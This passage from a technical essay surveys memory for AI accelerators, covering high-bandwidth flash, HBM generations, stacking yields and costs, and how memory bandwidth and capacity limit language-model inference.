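The placement of data matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues calculate that if data is scattered at random, the busiest plane has about 1.5 times the average load. The accelerator has to wait for that plane, so it loses about a third of the bandwidth. They instead store weights in the order the model uses them and spread them evenly over the planes. With latency limited to 100 milliseconds, GPUs with six added HBF stacks each had 2.49 times the throughput per GPU of those with only HBM.

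The papers disagree most about writing to flash. Weights don't change while a model answers users, so they are easy to keep in flash. The KV cache is harder to keep there because it grows constantly. It holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model rereads for each new one. Ma and Patterson consider HBF unsuitable for a KV cache that changes with every query or token, and Oliveira and colleagues keep the cache in HBM.

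Wang and colleagues think flash can withstand the writing of KV cache. One-bit flash survives about 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing, or 55 a day for five years, so one terabyte of HBF could take 55 terabytes of writes a day. They estimate from traffic figures published by the AI company DeepSeek that a GPU writes 23–27 terabytes of KV cache a day.

That depends heavily on the model and the software. Yu and colleagues simulated Qwen3-32B on a GPU with eight HBF stacks. When the system took requests in order of arrival, the flash lasted 0.99 years. At their assumed capacity of 375 gigabytes per stack, that implies roughly 800 terabytes of writes a day, about 30 times the estimate from DeepSeek's traffic. The system kept pushing old conversations out of memory and writing them again when the user replied. Giving priority to requests whose KV cache was still in memory extended the flash's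 life to 4.23 years, and leaving 10% of the space free when admitting new requests extended it to 13.63 years.

HBF helped most when memory was scarce. Yu and colleagues ran the much larger model GLM-5.2 on 16 simulated GPUs. Adding HBF cut the time to finish a set of conversations by up to 56%, and by up to 87% when the conversations were five times as long. However, in the fastest setup for the shorter conversations, users waited an average of 182 milliseconds per token, up from 161, because the GPUs served more of them at once.

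Those gains came from adding eight HBF stacks to eight HBM stacks, which needs more silicon and more room in the package. Replacing half of the HBM with HBF still cut GLM-5.2's time by 45%. But it made Qwen3-32B, which already fitted in HBM, about 6% slower even with the best scheduling.

### No samples before 2027

In August 2025 Sandisk said it would deliver the first HBF samples in the second half of 2026. A year later it had only finished the design of the first die. TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026), citing notes from two banks, puts samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* lists the remaining steps, including getting enough working dies from each wafer, stacking them, and testing heat and endurance. Sandisk claims, based on internal tests, that one GPU with HBF can hold a model that needs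 eight GPUs with HBM.

It is also unclear where Sandisk will make HBF in volume. Sandisk shares its flash factories with Kioxia, which is neutral on HBF and is promoting a different design, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* ("SanDisk has bet on HBF, but there is nowhere to produce it yet", 2026).

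## From 2013: stacked memory bought bandwidth at a rising cost per gigabyte

High-bandwidth memory also gains by stacking, but its makers stack whole DRAM dies instead of cells. A first-generation stack delivered 128 gigabytes a second in 2013, and an HBM4 stack delivers 2,048 or more in 2026. Bandwidth per stack has thus grown 24% a year, more than twice the recent rate for DRAM density. But a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising.

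### From wafer to stack

An HBM wafer starts out much like any other DRAM wafer. The maker then etches holes into the silicon, fills them with metal and grinds away the back of the wafer until the metal shows. Each filled hole is now a wire through the chip, called a through-silicon via. The wafer is now so thin that it needs a second wafer underneath for support. The maker adds tiny metal bumps to both faces, cuts out the dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the distance between neighbouring vias at about 40 micrometres, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less.

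HBM is fast mainly because it has many data connections, or pins. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 and a DDR5 module has 64, so the stack has 32 times the bandwidth when their pins run at the same speed. A circuit board can't carry that many wires side by side, so the stack and the processor sit on a shared interposer, a slab of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The wires are also very short, which saves energy.

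The stack has to sit right against the edge of the processor to keep the wires short. Patel and colleagues explain that only two of the four edges are available, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Once those two edges are full, the only way to add memory at the same distance is to stack higher.

This is very different from stacking flash, where the layers of a deck share one etch. Each extra layer of HBM is a complete DRAM die with its own capacitors, transistors and wiring, so twelve dies cost about twelve times as much as one. Stacking them puts more bits next to the processor without increasing the number of bits on each wafer.

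Some HBM assembly steps can be done for all the dies in a stack at once. SK hynix melts all the bumps in a stack together, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press them together with heat one at a time, which takes longer. But processing the dies together doesn't reduce the amount of silicon in the stack.

### From 128 to 4,096 gigabytes a second

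Ma and Patterson list the main features of the six generations up to HBM4. The last row describes the HBM4E samples that SK hynix sent to customers in June 2026.

| Generation | Year | Pins | Gigabits a second per pin | Gigabytes a second per stack | Most dies | Largest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 GB |
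| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 GB |
| HBM4E (samples) | 2026 | 2,048 | 16.0 | 4,096 | 12 | 48 GB |

Bandwidth is the number of pins times the speed of each pin. HBM4 has 2,048 pins, each carrying 8 gigabits a second, for a total of 16,384 gigabits, or 2,048 gigabytes, a second. Nearly all the growth in bandwidth up to HBM3E came from faster pins, but HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead.

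The HBM4 row follows the April 2025 standard from the industry body JEDEC, but the products on sale are faster. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give over 11 gigabits a second per pin, or about 2,800 gigabytes a second per stack. According to Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, Samsung has demonstrated 13 gigabits, or about 3,300 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator went into mass production with HBM4 in mid-2026. Wccftech reports that it has 288 gigabytes of memory and up to 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth. At those figures, each of its eight stacks would hold 36 gigabytes and deliver up to 2,750 gigabytes a second, with pins running at 10.7 gigabits a second. The actual speed may be lower, since the same outlet reported rumours in June that Nvidia had scaled back its HBM4 speeds.

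The industry was still moving from HBM3E to HBM4 in late 2026. *HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026), a comparison for investors, collects what the three makers said in October. SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter, and Samsung put HBM4 at about 60% of its HBM sales. HBM3E still made up most of Micron's HBM shipments in the 2026 financial year.

HBM4E is about a year behind. The SK hynix samples run at up to 16 gigabits a second per pin and are over 20% more power-efficient than HBM4, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, gives the capacity as 48 gigabytes, which means 32-gigabit dies instead of the 24-gigabit dies in Rubin's stacks. Samsung shipped its samples about three weeks earlier. As of June, neither company had announced volume production, and Micron plans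 to start in 2027.

### Why height can raise the cost

If each die has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, and one bad bond ruins the stack, a stack of n dies works with probability 0.99^n, which is 92% for 8 dies, 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for 12 dies, which is slightly too low.) A failed stack wastes the good dies in it.

Height has one advantage, because a taller stack spreads the cost of its base die over more gigabytes. Suppose the base die costs as much as one DRAM die, and ignore other assembly costs. The cost per gigabyte, compared with that of a bare HBM die, is then

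(1 + 1/n) / p^n

where p is the chance that each die bonds correctly. The table works this out for 99% and for 97%.

| DRAM dies | Working stacks (99% per die) | Relative cost per GB | Working stacks (97% per die) | Relative cost per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 1.22 | 78% | 1.44 |
| 12 | 89% | 1.22 | 69% | 1.56 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.25 | 61% | 1.73 |

At a 99% success rate per die, doubling the stack from 8 dies to 16 adds about 2% to the cost per gigabyte, but at 97% it adds 20%. Makers rarely publish their success rates. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reports a "reliability yield" above 70% from Samsung's internal tests. If that is the share of 12-die stacks that work, the success rate is about 97% per die, but it could also be the share of finished stacks that pass a stress test.

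The chance of success probably also falls as the stack grows. A slight tilt that does no harm in one layer can add up over twelve. Taller stacks also need thinner dies, because the stack must be as tall as the processor beside it. Up to HBM3E the limit was 720 micrometres, an average of 55 for each of 12 DRAM dies and a base die. JEDEC raised it to 775 micrometres for HBM4, but that still leaves an average of only 46 for each of 16 DRAM dies and a base die. Thinner dies warp and break more easily.

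Patel and colleagues think makers lose more on the wafer, before assembly, than in bonding. One reason is that the upper dies get their power through vias in the dies below, and refreshing the memory draws a lot of power. SK hynix put almost six times as many power vias into HBM3E, which cut the voltage lost on the way up the stack by as much as 75%, but the added vias take up room on every die they pass through.

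### Three or four wafers for the bits of one

Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix chips from the same DRAM generation, 1z. The ordinary DDR4 die holds 0.296 gigabits per mm² and the HBM3 die 0.16, so the HBM needs 1.85 times as much silicon for the same number of bits.

The full difference is larger. Micron told investors in December 2025 that HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and that the ratio increases with each HBM generation. By May 2026 the company put the ratio above three, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026). TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) puts it at three to four.

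Die area explains a factor of 1.85, which leaves a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. An older process probably explains part of that. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) reports that Micron still makes the DRAM in HBM4 on 1β, while its ordinary DRAM is moving to the denser 1γ. If 1γ is about 20% denser, a factor of 1.35 to 1.8 is left. Defects would explain the rest if HBM makers lost 26–44% more of their bits to them than DDR5 makers do. The 31% loss in the table for 12 dies at 97% is within that range.

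The wafer ratio is better evidence of cost than any price, because a shortage doesn't change how many good bits come out of a wafer. It probably understates the difference in cost, since an HBM wafer also needs vias and extra bumps, and each stack needs a base die and assembly.

### What prices to 2025 can show about cost

Ma and Patterson find that the price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. But from 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4 fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. They attribute the rise in HBM prices to the growing difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser dies.

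That explanation is about cost, but their data are prices. The HBM figures come from a single 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the figure for 2025 was presumably a forecast. The DDR4 figures come from a private collection of advertised prices, whose title covers only the years to 2024. The comparison is therefore between one bank's estimates for HBM, which a few large customers buy under contract, and advertised prices for DDR4, an ageing standard.

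The change in relative prices is still plausible. On Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of HBM relative to DDR4 roughly doubled in two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 per year. HBM's premium over DDR5 rose at a similar rate from Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2024 to DRAMeXchange's for late 2025.

Whether HBM became more expensive to make is harder to judge, because profit margins changed too. If the gross margin is the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, then

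price = cost / (1 − margin)

A maker that raised its margin from 50% to 63% would raise its price 1.35-fold without any change in cost. Margins have since moved by more than that. Micron's gross margin on all its products was 56.8% in the quarter it reported in December 2025, and it forecast 81% for two quarters later. Those margins correspond to prices of 2.3 and 5.3 times its costs. Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the research firm Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and it's hard to see how manufacturing costs could triple in that time.

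The rising wafer ratio suggests that HBM became more expensive to make relative to ordinary DRAM. The 1.35-fold increase doesn't measure how much more expensive, because an unknown part of it is profit.

### Base dies made like logic chips

Until HBM4, base dies used flat transistors, like those in ordinary DRAM. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected HBM4 base dies to use the fin-shaped transistors of logic chips, which switch faster and use less energy. SK hynix chose TSMC to make its base die. Patel and colleagues expected Micron to use a foundry too, but Micron made its own base die for HBM4. According to TrendForce, Micron will switch to TSMC for HBM4E.

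Better transistors help because most of HBM's energy goes into moving data through the interface. Patel and colleagues estimate that share at about 95%, with only 5% going into reading and writing the cells. At their figure of 2 picojoules for each bit leaving the chip, a stack delivering 2,048 gigabytes a second uses about 33 watts just to move data, which a better memory cell would hardly reduce.

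A base die made in a logic process could also hold the circuits that control the DRAM, which now sit on the processor, or even do some of the calculations. Ma and Patterson say that calculating on the base die would cut power to between a half and a third by shortening the path the data travels, though bandwidth would stay the same. Micron's first HBM4E will follow the JEDEC standard. Customised versions will come later, and Otto reports that customers are willing to pay extra for them.

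JEDEC is working on a cheaper way to connect HBM4's DRAM dies. Its SPHBM4 standard combines them with a base die that has fewer pins, so the stack can sit on an ordinary package substrate instead of an interposer.

Custom base dies could make HBM harder to compare and replace. A maker can sell a standard stack to any customer, but it can sell a stack with one customer's circuits in it only to that customer. Custom base dies also make the memory depend on the same advanced logic factories as the accelerators.

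### Hybrid bonding keeps slipping

Hybrid bonding would remove the bumps. The maker polishes two dies until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that their copper pads join directly. Without the gaps, more dies fit under the same height limit and heat escapes more easily, which helps because DRAM leaks charge faster when it is hot. Patel and colleagues, citing data from large cloud companies, say HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures.

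HBM makers have discussed using hybrid bonding in the next generation of memory for years, first for HBM4 and then for HBM4E. But the HBM4E samples SK hynix shipped in June still use its moulding method, according to ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026). An improved version of that method lowered resistance to heat flow by 17%.

Hybrid bonding became much less urgent when JEDEC allowed taller stacks, because 16 dies now fit with bumps. Makers also struggle to bond even two dies this way at an acceptable cost, and a 16-die stack needs 16 successful bonds in a row. Hybrid bonding can make far more connections per square millimetre than HBM needs, so HBM makers would be paying for precision they can't fully use.

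The case for it gets stronger at 20 dies, where the height limit of 775 micrometres leaves only 37 micrometres for each die and its share of the gaps. The limit could rise again, but 775 micrometres is also the standard thickness of a silicon wafer, so a taller stack would need either a thicker processor beside it, which current equipment isn't designed to handle, or some way of raising the processor.

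### Progress in memory, or more silicon

About half of HBM's improvement in capacity came from using more silicon. The capacity of the largest stack doubled four times from HBM to HBM4, a 16-fold increase. Two of those doublings came from stacking four times as many dies, which the customer pays for, and two from putting four times as many bits on each die. The dies in the stacks that Rubin uses hold three times as much as in 2013, which is growth of only 9% a year.

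Bandwidth is different because each die now delivers more of it. The first HBM delivered 32 gigabytes a second per die, and Rubin's 12-die stacks deliver 229 per die, an increase of 16% a year. This measure is imperfect because it ignores die size and packaging costs, but a sevenfold gain per die can't come just from buying more dies.

The step from Nvidia's previous accelerator, the GB300, to Rubin is an even clearer case. SemiAnalysis reports that memory capacity stayed the same while bandwidth rose about 2.8-fold. Doubling the number of pins doubled the bandwidth, and faster pins raised it another 1.4-fold.

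Very little of this came from better memory cells. Micron's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* describes its HBM4 as "well-established" 1β DRAM on a new base die, with over 60% higher performance than the previous generation and 20% lower power. The cells were never the limit on bandwidth. Patel and colleagues estimate that the cells in one HBM die could supply 16 times as much data as the die's connections can carry.

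HBM's bandwidth therefore comes mostly from research on circuits, vias and packaging. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that packaging, more than the memory itself, now limits further growth. Engineers could keep making progress in these areas even if the DRAM cell doesn't improve, but they would face different limits, such as heat, the length of the processor's edge and the share of stacks that work.

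It is less clear whether this research made bandwidth cheaper. The price per unit of bandwidth apparently rose from 2023 to 2025. Improved technology in HBM4 may have lowered it briefly, before the shortage more than cancelled the saving. The GB300's HBM3E delivers about 27 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte of capacity, so at $9–15 per gigabyte, each gigabyte a second costs 33–55 cents. HBM4 in Rubin delivers 76 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte. Bernstein's forecast implies a price of around $18 per gigabyte before the tripling, or 24 cents for each gigabyte a second. At $53, after the tripling, it would be 69 cents.

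Nvidia has responded by planning shorter stacks. Its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, is reportedly moving from 12 dies per stack to 8 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). SemiAnalysis's explanation, reported in Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*, is that running AI models depends more on the cost of bandwidth than of capacity. A stack with 8 dies has as many pins as one with 12, so Nvidia can keep the bandwidth while using a third fewer DRAM dies.

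The loss of capacity could be large. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, reports that some Rubin Ultra samples have 192 or 256 gigabytes, compared with the terabyte Nvidia originally announced and the 288 gigabytes in Rubin. Doubts about whether 12-die HBM4E would be ready in time also contributed to the smaller configurations. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reports that Samsung and SK hynix aim to start volume shipments of 8-die HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027.

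## From 2017: how memory limits the speed of AI accelerators

Nvidia can give up HBM capacity more easily than bandwidth because bandwidth usually determines how fast a language model generates text. Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer does very little arithmetic per byte read from memory when it generates text, so memory usually limits its speed. It does far more arithmetic per byte when it processes a prompt or during training, so arithmetic is usually the limit there. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth was still growing in the early 2020s, but at a fixed precision it has barely grown since 2022.

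### The roofline model

An accelerator finishes a job when it has fetched all the data and done all the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. Engineers call this the roofline model:

speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Speed here means operations per second, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 591 operations per byte. Memory limits the speed of any program whose arithmetic intensity is below 591.

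A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the H100 has to fetch every weight from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3,350 gigabytes a second. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic comes to 140 billion operations and takes 0.07 milliseconds. The processor is busy about 0.3% of the time, and the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.

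The H100 can serve more users while reading almost the same amount of data from memory. It can apply each weight it fetches to every user's next token, which raises the intensity from 2 operations per byte to 2 per byte for each user. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 simultaneous users (591/2). Up to that point, each extra user barely slows the others, and the chip's total output rises from 48 tokens a second to about 14,000.

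### Long contexts and the KV cache

That calculation leaves out the KV cache, which each user has separately. If the model has the same shape as the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token of context. At 8 bits, that is 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens. The time to produce one token for everyone is then

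t = (W + B × K) / bandwidth

where W is the size of the weights, B the number of users and K the size of one user's KV cache. With 8,000 tokens of context, each extra user adds 0.39 milliseconds of fetching but only about 0.08 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic never catches up, however many users share the chip. For this model, that is true of any context longer than about 1,500 tokens.

The H100 would run out of memory long before it reached 300 users. It has 80 gigabytes, and the weights leave 10 for KV caches, enough for seven users with 8,000 tokens each. The roofline model doesn't account for memory capacity, so *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, compares arithmetic with both bandwidth and capacity. It finds that the two ratios vary widely with the agent's task and the AI model's design.

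The table repeats the calculation for the GB300, Nvidia's leading accelerator before Rubin. The memory and bandwidth figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as the H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

| 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
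| Memory | 80 GB | 278 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB a second | 8 TB a second |
| Time to fetch the weights | 21 milliseconds | 8.8 milliseconds |
| Highest speed for one user | 48 tokens a second | 114 tokens a second |
| Users before arithmetic limits, without KV caches | about 300 | about 310 |
| Users who fit with 8,000 tokens of context each | 7 | 158 |
| Users who fit with 128,000 tokens each | 0 | 9 |

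Rubin, at up to 22 terabytes a second, could fetch the same weights in 3.2 milliseconds.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, have especially long contexts. In an article on the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, NVIDIA (2026) reported that the median context across 230 coding and office tasks grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by response 300. For the model in the table, 200,000 tokens would take up 33 gigabytes per user.

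### Why prefill and training are different

The model reads a prompt in a phase called prefill. It already has all the tokens, so it can process them together and use each weight thousands of times per fetch. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the H100 needs about 570 milliseconds for the arithmetic and still only 21 milliseconds to fetch the weights. Training also processes many tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits its speed too, although moving data between chips can slow it down.

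*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on an Intel server processor. It compared GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, with BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once. The two models are about the same size and do a similar amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because its arithmetic intensity was orders of magnitude lower. Both models ran for a single user, and the paper notes that the result may not apply to large batches or to summarising long documents, which is mostly prefill.

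Real requests combine both phases. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the rack fetches 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. For B simultaneous users, the times for a whole batch are roughly:

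- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds, two thirds of it for prefill
- fetching: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, nearly all of it for decode

With a method called chunked prefill, the rack starts processing the next prompts while it is still generating the current answers. This gives the processors work to do when they would otherwise be waiting for data. The batch then takes as long as the arithmetic or the data transfer, whichever total is larger. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack, or 12 per accelerator.

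These are ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 and found that the accelerators reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The second figure includes time lost in communication between chips. Applying both percentages to the formulas above raises the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500, so in practice memory and communication remain the limit at many more users than the specifications suggest.

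Epoch AI calculates that the crossover drops to 130 users at 25,000 tokens of input, because prefill arithmetic grows faster than prompt length. Yet in the same article it describes long requests as "more deeply memory-bound". Both can be true, depending on whether the system has already processed the text. A new long document needs a lot of prefill arithmetic. An agent at its hundredth step has mostly old context, so if the system has kept the KV cache, most of the remaining work is fetching that cache for each new token.

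Long inputs slow output in either case. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs. With inputs 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens, they could write only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many.

### How fast the gap has grown

Gholami and colleagues report the best-known figures for the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold (3.0 times every two years), DRAM bandwidth 100-fold (1.6 times) and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold (1.4 times).

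The baseline for arithmetic speed is the R10000, a 1990s processor used to report how much computing it took to train an early neural network. It worked with long, precise numbers, whereas AI accelerators reach their highest speeds with short ones. Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain in computing speed. Without that gain, arithmetic speed would have grown less than 6,000-fold. Shorter numbers also helped memory, but by less.

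The gap is much smaller in comparisons that hold the number format fixed. Ma and Patterson compare the 64-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's GPUs with their bandwidth. The table also includes Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 accelerators, which ALLPCB republished. The last row uses the 8-bit figures for the H100 and GB300.

| Comparison | Period | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
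| Gholami and colleagues, peak | 20 years | 60,000 times | 100 times | 38% a year |
| Ma and Patterson, 64-bit | 2012–2022 | 80 times | 17 times | 17% a year |
| Epoch AI, fixed format | 2010–2023 | doubles every 2.3 years | doubles every 4 years | 14% a year |
| H100 to GB300, 8-bit | 2022–2025 | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1–2% a year |

The gap between 8-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has almost stopped growing, although Ma and Patterson expect it to keep growing. The GB300 has twice as many processor dies as the H100 but only 1.6 times as many HBM stacks (eight instead of five). Bandwidth kept up because each stack became 1.5 times as fast, while each die became only 1.25 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

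The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth did grow for chips using 4-bit numbers. The GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit rate. Its memory delivers only 4.8 times as many weights a second, because each weight takes half as many bits and the bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. But Epoch AI estimates that, across all installed AI chips, total memory bandwidth grew faster than total arithmetic capacity, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

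Memory capacity is a separate problem. Gholami and colleagues found that every two years from 2018 to 2022, the largest transformers grew 410-fold while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. Model size couldn't keep growing at that rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, only nine times as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

### Fetching less, and using each fetch more

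Batching, or serving many users from the same fetch, is the most important way round the memory limit, but it makes each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies gives MLPerf benchmark results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens a second in total and 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, total output rose 61-fold to 48,929 tokens a second, but each user's speed fell to a fifth, or 32. The slowest tenth of users also waited more than nine seconds for the first token, instead of 0.2. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) treats this as a trade-off between speed and cost per token, and calculates the best combinations available given limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network.

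Lower precision helps even a single user. Gholami and colleagues say that operators can fairly easily reduce weights to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, which cuts a model's size and response time by a factor of up to eight. Going below 4 bits is much harder. Operators can also delete up to 80% of the weights if they remove redundant ones individually, but only about 30% if they must remove whole neurons. Removing individual weights leaves an irregular pattern that is hard to exploit on ordinary hardware.

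Model designers have made KV caches much smaller. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token and computes directly on that summary. According to Epoch AI's figures, its cache takes up 35 kilobytes per token, about a fifth of the 164 kilobytes in the Llama example, though the model has 14 times as many weights. This requires roughly four times as much attention arithmetic in decode, but the tradeoff is worthwhile when the processor is mostly idle, waiting for data. Sparse attention saves bandwidth by fetching only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to the next token.

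Speculative decoding also uses spare arithmetic capacity. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. Each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for decode but only 1.6 to 2 times for whole requests, since the method doesn't speed up prefill. It also doesn't help once arithmetic limits speed.

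People training a model can make a similar exchange when memory capacity is short. They normally store the intermediate results of every layer until the end of a training step, but they can instead discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues say this cuts memory use up to fivefold for 20% more arithmetic.

### Splitting prefill from decode

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators, so each group can use the batch size and layout that suit its work. According to Nexithon Technologies, a 2026 paper on a system called TaiChi found that sharing accelerators, as chunked prefill does, works better when the first token must come quickly, and splitting them works better when later tokens must come quickly. TaiChi combines the two methods, and completed up to 40% more requests within the time limits for both first and later tokens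 than the better of the two methods alone.

Splitting takes a lot of memory because both groups need a copy of the weights. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 had up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two have the same memory bandwidth, and the GB300 has only about 1.5 times the memory capacity and 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis explains that the larger memory let one rack hold a wider arrangement of prefill and decode that did not fit on the GB200. Extra capacity can therefore add little throughput until there is enough to fit a better arrangement, which can then increase throughput substantially.

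### Moving old context to cheaper memory

Agents return to the same context repeatedly, often after waiting for a program to run or a user to reply. If the operator deletes their KV caches during the wait, the accelerator has to process the whole context again. SemiAnalysis says that long conversations force operators to move KV caches from HBM to ordinary DRAM and flash drives, and that moving them efficiently has become a large part of the work of serving agents.

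The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight B300 accelerators, with and without a shared store of flash drives. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for eight hours with 512 active sessions taken from records of real coding agents. The flash store raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies. The share of requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the flash, 60% of the prefill work was recalculating context that the system had already processed.

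The flash saved arithmetic that a lack of memory had made necessary, but it didn't make decode faster. Avoiding 60% of prefill could explain a gain of at most 2.5-fold, and the rest probably came from better scheduling or more active sessions. The comparison was with a system that used only HBM, and the gain over one that already moved old caches to ordinary DRAM would presumably be smaller. WEKA also sells storage, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

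### Machines that keep the model in SRAM

Adding GPUs speeds up a single user only to a point. A server with eight B200 accelerators can fetch 64 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, so it could read the 70-gigabyte model in 1.1 milliseconds. But each chip holds only part of every layer, so the chips typically have to exchange results twice per layer. If each exchange took 5 microseconds, the 160 exchanges for 80 layers would add 0.8 milliseconds to every token. More chips would shorten the fetch but not the exchanges. Ma and Patterson argue that networks for decode should prioritize short delays over high bandwidth, since the messages are small and frequent.

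SRAM is much faster than HBM, and the companies Groq and Cerebras built machines that relied on it alone. Groq used many ordinary-sized chips, while Cerebras made a single processor out of a whole wafer. But SRAM takes up a lot of area. At the 32 megabits per mm² of TSMC's N5 process, 70 gigabytes would cover about 17,500 mm², which is the area of 22 very large dies with no room left for logic. A trillion weights at 4 bits would need seven times as much. SRAM density is growing at only 3% a year, so new processes won't help much. Ma and Patterson report that language models outgrew both companies' on-chip memory, and that both had to add external DRAM.

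SRAM machines have since found a market among customers who will pay for speed. Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, and Nvidia absorbed Groq's team in a $20 billion deal, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. IntuitionLabs reports that Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX was in production by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese survey of the market, says Nvidia will combine Groq's chips with Rubin, using SRAM for speed and HBM for the capacity that long contexts need. Google uses both kinds of memory in one accelerator, the TPU 8i, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM at 8.6 terabytes a second and more SRAM than earlier designs.

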